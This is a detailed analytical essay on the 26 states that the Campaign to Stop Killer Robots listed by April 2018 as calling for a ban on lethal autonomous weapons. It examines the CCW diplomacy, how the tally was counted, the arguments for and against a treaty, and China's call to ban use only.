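# The 26 states that called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons by April 2018

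## How the list was kept, and the first 22 states, 2013 to 2017

By 13 April 2018, 26 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The number comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2018), a four-page paper dated the last day of a week of United Nations talks in Geneva. The Campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants such weapons prohibited, kept the tally itself. Each state had made its own statement since May 2013 that the Campaign judged to be a call for a ban. No treaty or common declaration bound the 26 together.

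Twenty-two of the 26 states were on the list by the end of 2017. The other four, Austria, China, Djibouti and Colombia, joined during the April 2018 meeting. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) counted 84 participating countries at that meeting. China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, according to a footnote to its entry on the list.

Diplomats call the subject lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a usage that Human Rights Watch (2017) dates to 2013. States have never agreed on exactly what the term covers.

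### A framework treaty that runs on consensus

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. In *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen describe it as an umbrella, a framework to which states add protocols with rules on particular weapons. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind by wars. The convention had 125 parties at the end of 2018, though not all of them had accepted every protocol.

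Supporters of a ban often cite Protocol IV, the blinding-laser protocol, as a precedent. Most accounts date it to 1995, but Boulanin and colleagues date it to 1996. It outlawed a weapon before armies were using it widely, which is what "preemptive" means in this debate. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reports that Algeria pointed out that the protocol had not harmed the civilian laser industry, and that Egypt pointed out that states had not needed to define the weapon in advance. But Protocol IV, as Boulanin and colleagues summarise it, prohibits only the use and transfer of blinding lasers, while the Campaign wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that also covered development and production.

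The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that all the others want. Adding states to the list therefore could not secure a ban within the CCW as long as one state objected. States can avoid this obstacle by negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008).

### From the Human Rights Council to the expert group

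Governments first debated the subject at the UN Human Rights Council, where Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on what he called lethal autonomous robotics on 30 May 2013. He asked states for national moratoria rather than a ban. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013), 20 nations responded on the topic. Of these, only Pakistan supported a ban, and only the United Kingdom said it opposed both a ban and a moratorium. The British delegate considered existing international law sufficient.

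Several delegations, including the European Union, Austria and the United States, said in one form or another that the Council was the wrong place (UN Geneva, 2013). Brazil and France suggested the CCW. That autumn sixteen states backed the idea at the UN General Assembly, and on 15 November 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to it. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) reproduces the mandate, which was for a four-day informal meeting to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. It committed nobody to negotiate anything, so an opponent of a ban had little reason to block it. The consensus was therefore perhaps less surprising than Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) suggested when it called it "a rare feat in today's traditional disarmament diplomacy".

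Three informal meetings of experts followed, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. At the third, states recommended a more formal process, and that December the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference agreed, again by consensus, to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) (Human Rights Watch, 2016). According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016*, the GGE was to meet for ten days in 2017. In January 2017, Human Rights Watch complained that the process was "aiming low and going slow". The CCW ran short of money that year and cancelled meetings, and the GGE did not meet until 13 November.

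### How the Campaign counted

The Campaign launched in London on 23 April 2013, five weeks before the Human Rights Council debate. Some of its members had worked on the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers (Human Rights Watch, 2013), so they had experience persuading governments one at a time. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign and wrote most of the record.

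For the 2013 debate, the Campaign transcribed speeches from the UN's webcast. Wareham's *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) prints them "as delivered" and notes where a delegate departed from the prepared text. For the CCW meetings, Wareham and her colleagues worked from statements posted online and their own notes of the meetings. The Campaign put the results into its "Country Views" papers, which it reissued from time to time. Each paper has one list of the states calling for a ban, with the date each first did so, and another of every state that has spoken on the subject, with the date of its first statement. The papers include no quotations or references, so the April 2018 paper records that Peru called for a ban on 12 December 2016 but not what Peru said.

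The Campaign did not add states to its list on the basis of group statements. Under the list of 26, it noted that a group of African states had said such weapons should be banned, and that the Non-Aligned Movement had called for a legally binding instrument with "prohibitions or restrictions". The Non-Aligned Movement has well over a hundred members, so counting them would have multiplied the total several times, but it would also have treated a request for "restrictions" as a request for a ban.

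States that ask for human control but never use the word "ban" are harder to classify. The Campaign held that the two demands are the same. Human Rights Watch told the April 2018 meeting that a requirement of meaningful human control and a prohibition are "two sides of the same coin", provided that the control is "truly meaningful". As a point about rules, this is right or nearly right, because requiring meaningful human control over every weapon has the same legal effect as banning weapons without it.

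A government can consider human control essential and still think that existing law secures it. Human Rights Watch (2015) estimated that nearly two-thirds of the government statements at the opening session in April 2015 mentioned the need for meaningful human control. The ban list had only five states on it at the time, so the Campaign was not adding every government that spoke up for human control. It seems to have required a call for new law, and to have accepted one framed around control. Colombia was added in April 2018 for what Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) describes as a call for a treaty to retain meaningful human control. This criterion is inferred from which states were listed, since the Country Views papers state none.

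### The first 22

The dates below are the Campaign's. Nearly all of them fall on days when the CCW was meeting, and the total rose in jumps.

| Occasion | States added, with date of first call | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council, May 2013 | Pakistan (30 May) | 1 |
| First informal CCW meeting, May 2014 | Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See (13 May); Cuba (16 May) | 5 |
| Second informal CCW meeting, April 2015 | Ghana (16 April); Bolivia (17 April) | 7 |
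| Week of the CCW's annual meeting, November 2015 | Zimbabwe (12 November); State of Palestine (13 November) | 9 |
| Third informal CCW meeting, April 2016 | Algeria, Costa Rica (11 April); Mexico (13 April); Chile, Nicaragua (14 April) | 14 |
| CCW Review Conference, December 2016 | Panama, Peru, Argentina (12 December); Venezuela, Guatemala (13 December) | 19 |
| First GGE meeting, November 2017 | Brazil, Iraq (13 November); Uganda (17 November) | 22 |

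Six of these states (Pakistan, Bolivia, Zimbabwe, Panama, Peru and Venezuela) called for a ban in their first statements on the subject, if the Campaign's two sets of dates are right. Uganda probably did too, since neither set records an earlier statement from it. The other fifteen spoke on the subject before they called for a ban, in Brazil's case four and a half years before.

The statements behind the dates vary in scope and strength. Algeria's was comprehensive. In April 2016 it asked for "a prohibition of acquisition, design, development, testing, deployment and transfer and use", in a legally binding instrument. Eight months later, Argentina spoke of a "preemptive prohibition of the development of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Mexico wanted a treaty but added that states need not negotiate it in the CCW. Brazil's statement of November 2017 is the weakest of the four, at least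 in the words that Human Rights Watch quotes in support of its entry. It said that certain systems with autonomous capabilities "will prove to be incompatible with international humanitarian law", which is closer to a legal prediction than to a demand. Acheson also heard Brazil say that week that it wanted a legally binding instrument, and that it did not entirely reject the milder option of a political declaration.

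The states also differed on which weapons they meant. Mexico described its proposal as preventive because the weapons did not yet exist, while Egypt told the GGE in 2017 that the category could include existing systems.

Pakistan is first on the list and the oddest case. In the Campaign's own transcript of 30 May 2013, the Pakistani delegate, Mariam Aftab, said that the international community "should consider a ban on the use of lethal autonomous robotics", and she cited the blinding-laser protocol as the model. Other records of the speech report a stronger call. UN Geneva's summary has Pakistan recommending prohibition outright, and The Express Tribune's *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons* quotes Aftab as asking for "a complete ban". The newspaper may have had a prepared text, as Wareham mentions that Pakistan dropped some language on delivery. If the transcript is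 right, Pakistan asked states only to consider a ban, and only on use. China later got a footnote for much the same limit to use, but Pakistan did not. Aftab also wanted restrictions at the earliest possible stage of development, and a year later Pakistan asked the CCW for a preemptive ban in a new protocol. By November 2017 it supported a prohibition on development, production and use. Pakistan therefore belongs on the list, but perhaps from May 2014.

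Thirteen of the 22 states were Latin American or Caribbean, and nine of those joined in 2016. Five were African (Egypt, Ghana, Zimbabwe, Algeria and Uganda) and three were Asian (Pakistan, the State of Palestine and Iraq). The Holy See was the only one in Europe. No member of the European Union or NATO had joined, nor had any state from East Asia, South-East Asia or the Pacific.

At the end of 2017 the list also included none of the six states that Human Rights Watch names as investing heavily in autonomous weapons: China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. No permanent member of the Security Council was on it. According to Acheson, Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated their opposition to a ban at the November 2017 meeting. France and Germany called a prohibition premature and proposed a political declaration instead.

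### How far to trust it

There are fewer independent checks on the list than the number of documents suggests. Wareham coordinated the Campaign, wrote its meeting reports and later wrote *Stopping Killer Robots*. Acheson was reporting for Reaching Critical Will, a project of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which belongs to the Campaign. *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views* (Lewis 2020), from Harvard Law School, is the closest to an outside record. It links to original statements where it can, including Algeria's from April 2016. Lewis and his contributors found some of their material through the Campaign's list and the Human Rights Watch report, but they are much more cautious than either about what a statement proves. They say only that the documents "at least appear" to reflect a state's views.

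Still, the totals are consistent with other accounts from the time. *Ban support grows, process goes slow* (2016), by PAX, a Dutch member of the Campaign, gives the same five additions in April 2016 and the same total of 14. On 16 November 2017, when the tally stood at 21, Acheson published a count of "at least 20" states in favour of a prohibition.

The errors that turn up are clerical. Uganda is on the April 2018 ban list, dated 17 November 2017, but is missing from the same paper's list of the 85 states that had ever spoken. The second list is almost certainly wrong, because the paper has three states speaking for the first time in 2017, while the Campaign's later figures, as Human Rights Watch reports them, have four. Wareham's 2013 report also lists Uganda inconsistently, both among the states that addressed autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council and among those that did not.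 The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2017) places the State of Palestine ahead of Zimbabwe although its date is a day later, and the 2018 edition repeats the error. Algeria's call is dated 11 April 2016 in the list and 13 April in the Human Rights Watch notes. None of these errors changes the total on the ban list.

The count of 22 depends on how borderline statements are read. Zambia said in April 2016 that "a ban must be on the table" and called for a new treaty in November 2017. That same month, Kazakhstan called the need for a legally binding measure to prohibit or regulate the weapons "obvious". The Campaign listed neither state, presumably because both left room for regulation short of a ban. It never listed Sierra Leone either, though Acheson, who attended the November 2017 meeting, put it among the states repeating their support for a legally binding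 ban. Acheson also included China, which the Campaign did not list until the following April. Two observers from the same coalition had therefore judged the same week of speeches differently. A stricter reader could lower the count by questioning Brazil's inclusion, and a looser one could raise it to 24 or 25.

The list also did not show how much a state cared about a ban. States stayed on it without having to repeat their call. According to Human Rights Watch, Bolivia asked for a ban in April 2015 and objected to handing the right to life over to machines. As of August 2020, it had attended no other CCW meeting on the subject and made no other comment. Cuba had promoted a ban at meeting after meeting since 2014, but each counted as one state.

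Three of the 22 states on the list were not parties to the CCW and so had no say in its decisions. Egypt had signed the convention but never ratified it. Ghana and Zimbabwe had done neither, as Boulanin and colleagues point out. Zimbabwe attended none of the CCW's meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2019, while Egypt and Ghana attended as observers and argued for a new protocol. The other 19 states were parties, but a protocol would need the agreement of every party, so any one of the hundred or so others could block it.

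## The April 2018 meeting: four additions and the states that refused

The Group of Governmental Experts held its second meeting in Geneva from 9 to 13 April 2018, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. Delegates came from 84 states. Eighty were parties to the CCW, and the other four, Egypt, Ghana, Myanmar and Oman, were not. Wareham gives the number of parties as 79 but lists 80.

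After a day that began with general statements, delegates spent three sessions on the characteristics of the weapons and three on the interaction between humans and machines. Five outside experts spoke on Thursday morning. The agenda did not reach the options for dealing with the problem until Friday, which left one three-hour session for the question of a treaty.

States took no votes or formal decisions in April. The four governments that joined the ban list that month did so in speeches. States were to agree on a report by consensus in August, and the CCW's annual meeting in November was to decide what the group would do next.

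### What Austria, Djibouti and Colombia asked for

On the first day, according to Human Rights Watch, Austria asked states to ban autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. With other states, it also proposed that the CCW agree in November to a mandate for negotiating a legally binding instrument, and it made this proposal formally with Brazil and Chile that August. Austria had been speaking on the subject since May 2013. In November 2017 it set out its concerns but, on the Campaign's reading, did not call for a ban. It was the first member of the European Union on the list. In its own statement on the first day, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed the support from Austria and from the African states.

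The other three additions came in the Friday session on options. China wanted a protocol banning only the use of the weapons. Djibouti called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in its first recorded statement on the subject, although it had also attended the 2016 meeting. The African Group, to which Djibouti belongs, had asked for much the same thing on Monday. Djibouti was perhaps turning the group's position into a national one, as the Campaign wanted African governments to do.

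Colombia is the least clear of the three. Human Rights Watch uses the word "ban" for Austria and Djibouti but not for Colombia, which asked for a treaty on human control. Colombia had already asked for similar regulation "at the multilateral level" in April 2015, so that no machine would make life or death decisions. In December 2016 it called the weapons "unethical, and a military and legal threat", and its president, Juan Manuel Santos, endorsed a 2017 declaration by Nobel Peace laureates that called for a ban. The change in 2018 seems to be that Colombia explicitly asked for a treaty.

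The Campaign equated a treaty on human control with a ban, so it had a case for adding Colombia. But it did not apply this test evenly. Allison Pytlak, who covered the meeting for Reaching Critical Will, reported in *One coin, two sides* (2018) that Sri Lanka had reiterated the day before, a Monday, that a legally binding prohibition was the best approach. The Campaign left Sri Lanka off the ban list, though a count of 27 would have been about as defensible as 26.

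Twenty-three of the 26 states attended the April meeting. Bolivia, Ecuador and Zimbabwe are missing from the list of participants that Wareham reproduces. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) does include Ecuador and Zimbabwe, but it combines the participants of the April and August meetings, so those two states probably came only in August. If Zimbabwe attended either meeting, Human Rights Watch is wrong to say that it attended none of these meetings between 2014 and 2019.

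Nineteen of the 23 states spoke on their own behalf at least once, judging by the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Algeria, Ghana, Guatemala and Uganda did not. Wareham writes that most of the states already on the list repeated their support during the week, and names Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Egypt and Pakistan. At most 15 of the earlier 22 could have done so in national statements.

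### Why the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement did not count

Two much larger blocs also asked for new law. The African Group recommended a legally binding instrument "at the earliest" and said that fully autonomous weapons "that are not under human control should be banned". South Africa delivered the statement, according to Reaching Critical Will and the UN report, but Human Rights Watch attributes it to Benin, which was not among the 84 states in April but spoke for the group in August.

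In a working paper that Venezuela submitted in March, the Non-Aligned Movement called for a legally binding instrument containing both "prohibitions and regulations". The Campaign paraphrased this in its April list as "prohibitions or restrictions", which is weaker because a treaty with restrictions alone would satisfy it. The Movement's wording requires some prohibition but does not specify which weapons the treaty would prohibit and which it would only regulate.

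The Campaign quoted both texts and invited "national statements affirming support" for them. It had good reason not to treat membership of a bloc as a national position, because counting every member of the two blocs would have put South Africa and India on the ban list. South Africa read out the African Group's call for a ban, yet Human Rights Watch says that since that month the country has supported an instrument to *regulate* the weapons. India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, but it was investing in autonomous weapons and had voiced concern that the concept of meaningful human control might legitimise them.

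### Thirty-two for new law, twelve against

On 21 May 2018 the Campaign reissued its "Country Views" paper with two further lists. The first had 32 states that wanted to negotiate new international law on fully autonomous weapons, either as a separate treaty or a CCW protocol. These were the 26 plus Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Sri Lanka and Zambia. The second had 12 states that did not: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

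The comparison of 32 with 12 understates the opposition. Wareham's report on the April meeting, which reprints the May paper, also says that "approximately two dozen mostly European states" saw no need for new law at that time, which is about twice the 12. About half of the states that had spoken on the subject were on neither list, including Canada, India, Italy and Japan.

During the April meeting, five of the twelve explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law: France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but Israel are permanent members of the Security Council. China, the fifth permanent member, had just joined the list of states calling for a ban.

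Human Rights Watch reports that seven of the twelve were developing autonomous weapons, or weapons with autonomous functions: Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Spain, by contrast, told the April meeting that it had no lethal autonomous weapons systems and did not intend to develop or acquire any. Two successive German coalition agreements committed the government to work towards a ban on weapons that lack human control, though German officials did not support treaty negotiations. Belgium's parliament endorsed a ban on use in July 2018, two months after the Campaign had listed the country as an opponent. For these three governments, the dispute was mostly about whether and when new law was needed.

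### The opponents' reasons and the replies

The United States held that existing international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, was sufficient to address the humanitarian concerns. Russia has also argued that restrictions in existing law "fully cover" highly autonomous weapons. The United Kingdom considered legal reviews of new weapons enough. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Australia, Belgium and Bulgaria also stressed these reviews.

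Pakistan answered that legal reviews were insufficient, and that week's expert panel gave this view some support. Mary Cummings, a Duke University professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, described the difficulty of certifying autonomous systems. Delegates then asked whether a legal review would still be possible, and whether a weapon that keeps learning would need a new review for each use. Human Rights Watch (2018) objected more broadly that no specific international law prevented the trend towards such weapons.

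The opponents were right that the law already applies. An autonomous weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians would be unlawful to use among civilians with or without a new treaty. But existing law does not clearly contain a separate duty to keep a human in control. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records the point that terms such as human control "did not create an obligation" under humanitarian law, although states could derive their use from the need to comply with it. A government concerned only with compliance therefore has little reason to want a treaty, but one that wants a human to decide even when a machine could comply can find support in existing law only in the Martens Clause, which appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The African Group, Greece, Mexico and Panama all invoked that clause in April.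 Human Rights Watch (2018) wanted the CCW to write the clause's implications for autonomous weapons into law.

Russia also objected that the group had no working definition of the weapons, and states disagreed widely about what one should cover. Russia wanted to exclude existing systems with a high degree of autonomy, and Greece wanted to leave out defensive weapons such as those that intercept missiles. Cuba, which favoured a ban, wanted to include semi-autonomous weapons and specifically drones, while Sweden said that remotely piloted weapons were outside the group's scope. One proposed description was a system with neither human control after activation nor subordination to the chain of command. Another was a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which few if any weapons of 2018 would have met, so a treaty based on it would have prohibited almost nothing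 that armies were then building.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots replied that the weapons should be defined by what humans no longer do. In its closing statement, it suggested that delegates concentrate on the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets. Noel Sharkey made a similar point on the Tuesday for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that helped found the Campaign. ICRAC (2018) warned against "chasing definitions of LAWS down the rabbit hole of AI". South Africa accepted the case for a working definition but did not want the search for one to hold up everything else.

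This answer narrows the problem, but states would still have to agree on how much control is enough. The African Group itself noted that nobody had yet defined "human control". Still, the objection that negotiations must wait for a definition is hard to satisfy in a body that works by consensus, because any state that opposes the negotiations can also block the definition.

South Korea called it "premature" to negotiate a legally binding instrument and asked for more meetings to improve common understanding. Australia's foreign minister, Julie Bishop, had also called a ban "premature" in a letter the month before. Russia questioned the value of continuing such a speculative discussion. Two years earlier, Turkey had said it was hesitant about a general preemptive prohibition because the weapons did not exist.

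Supporters of a ban mostly agreed that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, but saw this as a reason to act soon. Wareham (2018), in *Time is running out*, an article for the first day of the meeting, argued that sensors and advances in artificial intelligence were making such weapons increasingly practical to design, and that governments had little time left to prevent them. Supporters usually cited the blinding-laser protocol as a precedent. Mines Action Canada, another of the Campaign's members, points out that all five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the protocol, and that it did not hold back other military uses of lasers.

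The precedent shows that states can act early, but it is less helpful in judging whether they could do so here. A laser built to blind people is a fairly distinct device, whereas delegates in April described autonomy as a spectrum across many kinds of weapon, with no obvious point at which it becomes a problem.

A related worry was that rules on weapons might restrict civilian technology. South Korea and India both said technology could help meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Thompson Chengeta, also speaking for the robotics academics, said that a ban would have "no negative impact" on socially beneficial uses of autonomy, robotics or AI. ICRAC (2018) expected a ban to direct more resources and specialists to those uses. The Campaign focused on selecting and engaging targets partly to address the same worry, since few civilian machines do either.

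The opponents' most substantial argument was that autonomous weapons might spare civilians. In its opening statement, Australia (2018) welcomed discussion of how new weapons technology would "increase precision" and help commanders meet their legal obligations. Israel had argued in 2014 that future autonomous weapons might comply better with the laws of war than human soldiers do.

Delegates heard two examples. One was an existing defensive system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It was probably the subject of the technical presentation the United States gave on the Wednesday. The other was an underwater vessel still under development. It would use sonar and an onboard ship registry to tell civilian ships from military ones, and would hold back or divert its torpedoes if it detected a civilian ship.

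The first example gives the opponents' case little support. According to the chair's summary, human operators oversee the system and can intervene, so a ban on weapons without meaningful human control might not cover it. The underwater vessel is more relevant, but ships are easier to classify than people, and the summary reports no test results for the vessel. Cummings thought autonomous weapons would be far more discriminating than humans, whose reactions lag, but only if engineers first solved the existing problems with computer perception. Viacheslav Pshikhopov, a Russian robotics researcher on the same panel, asked whether it was better to let a human operator make a wrong decision that killed people or to use a smart weapon that caused far fewer casualties.

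Human Rights Watch made a moral case instead of answering him with casualty figures. In its statement on human control, Human Rights Watch (2018) argued that weapons lack compassion and empathy, which it called "key checks on the killing of civilians". It also told the opening session that ethical and moral concerns "trump all" others. Dominique Lambert, a Belgian philosopher of science on the panel, added that nobody can hold a machine accountable or punish it.

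The claim about compassion is a prediction about who would die, so evidence could in principle show it to be wrong. Soldiers sometimes hold their fire out of pity, but they also kill out of fear or revenge. The claim that a machine should not decide to kill a person does not depend on how many people die. Someone who accepts it will want a ban even if Pshikhopov is right about casualties. Others will want to see the evidence first, and in April 2018 there was very little on either side.

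### The Franco-German declaration

France and Germany preferred a political declaration, which would not be legally binding. They had proposed one in November 2017 and gave more detail in a joint statement on the first day of the April meeting. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) quoted the proposal as saying that humans should make the "ultimate decisions" about lethal force and keep "sufficient control" over the weapons they use. Codes of conduct and confidence-building measures could follow, and a technology review could track new developments.

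Belgium, Bulgaria and Luxembourg supported the idea. Spain suggested adding a code of conduct, and Italy was interested but open to other proposals. Switzerland listed what such a text might contain, including a working definition, a commitment to a necessary level of human control and a reaffirmation of the duty to review new weapons.

Some supporters of the declaration saw it as a step towards a treaty. Luxembourg said that it "should be viewed as a first step, and not an end in itself". Argentina, which had been on the ban list since 2016, called a declaration a "short-term option" and proposed a list of best practices to go with it. But Wareham of the Campaign had written on the opening day that anything less than new international law would be "doomed to failure", and the Campaign urged states in its briefing note to resist measures short of a legally binding instrument.

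A declaration would have been quicker to write than a treaty, and it might have put some of the states that rejected new law on record in favour of human control. But it would not have stopped a government from building the weapons, and states that signed it could more easily have said the matter was settled. The CCW could also have adopted it only by consensus, and the United States did not support negotiating either a political document or a legal one.

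## China's call to ban use but not development or production

On the last morning of the April 2018 meeting, China's delegation expressed a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" (Kania 2018, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). People often say "ban the use" of a weapon when they mean a complete ban, so the Campaign asked the delegation what the protocol would cover. According to Wareham, the delegation answered that China supported a ban on use but not on development or production.

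The Campaign still put China on the ban list that day. It welcomed all four new states in its closing statement, which Human Rights Watch published, and noted that China's call was "limited to use only". It also urged every state to adopt national laws against development, production and use.

By 21 May the footnote to China's entry specified that China wanted to ban the use of the weapons, "but not their development or production". The asterisk for this footnote appears beside China's name in two of the paper's lists, but not in the list that gives the date of each call. The sentence that introduces the ban list also omits the limit and describes twenty-six countries as "calling for a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons". The limit was easy to leave out when reporting the call. Kania gave it in her first paragraph, but two paragraphs later counted twenty-six countries "now supporting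 such a measure".

### A definition that few weapons would meet

A few days before the announcement, China had released a position paper for the meeting. The paper listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons systems but did not call for a ban. The table below applies these characteristics to a fairly simple drone. An operator launches the drone over a battlefield, where its software finds and attacks enemy radars without human approval. The operator can recall the drone at any time before it strikes.

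| Characteristic | What China meant by it | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon can kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task" | Doubtful, because the operator can step in |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the device once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | No, because it attacks only radars |
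| Evolution | It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, if its software is fixed |

Kania took the list to mean that a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as a lethal autonomous weapon. On that reading, the recall function alone excludes the drone, so a protocol that banned the use of such weapons would still let an army build and use it.

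The Campaign would probably have called the same drone fully autonomous. In its closing statement, it asked for meaningful human control over target selection and engagement, and "for each individual attack". An operator who can recall a drone but does not know what it is about to hit hardly has that kind of control.

The fourth characteristic is that the weapon kills indiscriminately. Using such a weapon is already unlawful, so China's protocol would have added very little to the law. It also would not have taken away much that armies wanted, since a commander has little reason to field a weapon that nobody can stop or predict.

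The Chinese military's terminology is much broader. Kania cites a 2011 People's Liberation Army dictionary that defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that can distinguish targets is not indiscriminate, so it would not meet the fourth criterion in the diplomats' definition. Kania acknowledges that military thinking has changed since the dictionary was published.

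An academic article quoted in an online post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, describes China's definition as setting "an extremely high threshold" for legal regulation. The Chinese delegates interviewed for the article did not think the definition was narrow, and pointed to rapid advances in technology. That is a fair answer for autonomy and learning, which may well arrive sooner than sceptics expect. It is less convincing for the impossibility of termination, because better technology does not give an army a reason to build weapons it cannot switch off.

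The delegation may not have had these five characteristics in mind when it called for a ban. The words that Kania quotes refer to "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" and do not mention the paper. But China probably did mean weapons with all five characteristics, since it had released the definition that same week and four years later tied the idea of a protocol to such weapons.

### What China had already proposed in 2016

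China had already supported "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS" (quoted by Kania) sixteen months before the announcement, which the Campaign presented as a first. It did so in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016). The protocol was to resemble the one on blinding lasers and "fill the legal gap".

China's paper is dated 12 December 2016. The Campaign added three other states to its list that day, but not China. The omission is defensible, as a protocol on "issues related to" use might regulate the weapons without banning them. But the model that China named is a prohibition, so Acheson also had grounds for counting China as a supporter of a ban in November 2017. In April 2018, China newly used the word "ban" and said it wished to negotiate, but its proposal still covered only use, as it had in 2016.

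In its position paper of April 2018, China asked for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms", which was much closer to the position of a treaty's opponents. China also warned against prejudging the outcome in ways that might impede the development of AI. The paper gave little indication that China would call for a ban a few days later.

### Why China might have done it

Kania, who studies China's military strategy at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sees "a degree of strategic ambiguity" in China's position. She suggests China may have wanted to side with the states seeking a ban while keeping its freedom to develop the weapons. She notes that on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms.

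The coincidence is striking, but China could hold a contest for developers without being inconsistent, because it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, not their development. Kania's better evidence is the definition. Someone who read only the announcement would have thought that China opposed killer robots in general, because the definition that showed how few weapons it had in mind was in the position paper.

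Kania also suggests that China may have wanted to pressure the United States and other militaries "whose democratic societies are more sensitive to public opinion". She connects this with the Chinese military's idea of legal warfare, which includes using law to restrict an adversary and damage its legitimacy. China would have risked little by making the offer, since the United States and Russia opposed negotiations and China was unlikely to have to honour it soon. China could also have blocked any text that went beyond its own definition.

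However, she offers this only as a possibility and cites no Chinese document that states such an aim. China's later conduct also gives it little support. A government that wanted to embarrass Washington would have had good reason to repeat the call often, but China let it drop. When the Campaign asked, China's delegation also said plainly that its call covered only use, although a vaguer answer would have been better publicity.

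A more charitable explanation is that China had doubts about the weapons but did not want to give up the technology. It had supported multilateral talks since 2013, and Human Rights Watch notes that it had expressed concern about the danger to the strategic balance and arms control. Its 2017 plan for developing artificial intelligence called for deeper international cooperation on AI laws. China's record in international negotiations is mixed. Kania cites research by Iain Johnston showing that China after Mao accepted some arms control treaties that constrained it. She also notes that its reported rejection of a final report in 2017 contributed to the collapse of the UN's expert talks on information security.

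The Chinese military may not have wanted the weapons in question anyway. Kania thought it was unlikely to "unleash" fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, partly because the technology was still unreliable and partly because its command culture emphasizes central control. It seemed more comfortable than some other militaries with having a human supervise a weapon, but it still wanted to be sure of controlling the weapon. The drone that an operator can recall fits that preference. If Kania is right, China offered to give up using weapons it did not intend to use, and it could have made that offer out of sincere concern or cynicism.

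### How much a ban on use would restrain

The narrow definition is a weakness of the Chinese proposal, but the limit to use is easier to defend. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which most people would regard as a real arms control treaty, banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but not their possession. States added bans on developing, producing and stockpiling them in 1972 for biological weapons and in 1993 for chemical ones. A ban on use can therefore be a first stage toward a broader ban.

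The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons but not their development or production, has a mixed record. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, although both Italy and Ethiopia had joined the protocol. In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, though fear of retaliation probably mattered at least as much as the law. A state that keeps a weapon can change its mind about using it, and its rivals have to prepare for that. This is the main reason for wanting a ban on development and production too, especially for a weapon that armies do not yet have in large numbers.

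A ban on use may also be harder to enforce for autonomous weapons than for gas, which leaves recognisable injuries and chemical traces. An attack that a machine decided on may look the same as one that a person approved, and the same drone might be capable of both. Investigators would need the attacker's records to tell the difference.

A ban on development, however, could interfere with civilian research. Much of the software that lets a weapon find a target resembles civilian software, so inspectors would struggle to say which research was forbidden. China expressed concern about such interference in its paper, and Kania notes that the country's policy of "civil-military fusion" further blurs the line between civilian and military work. A ban on use alone would not require inspectors to distinguish between the two kinds of research. The blinding-laser protocol also does not ban development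 or production, but it does ban transfer, which China's call did not mention, according to Kania's and Wareham's accounts.

### Whether China belonged on the list

China's call fell short of the Campaign's own demand for a ban on development, production and use. But the list's title covered any state calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and a ban on use is a kind of ban. The Campaign had already listed Pakistan for a speech that went no further, so leaving China out on this ground alone would have been inconsistent. The Campaign also disclosed the limit of China's call in the footnote.

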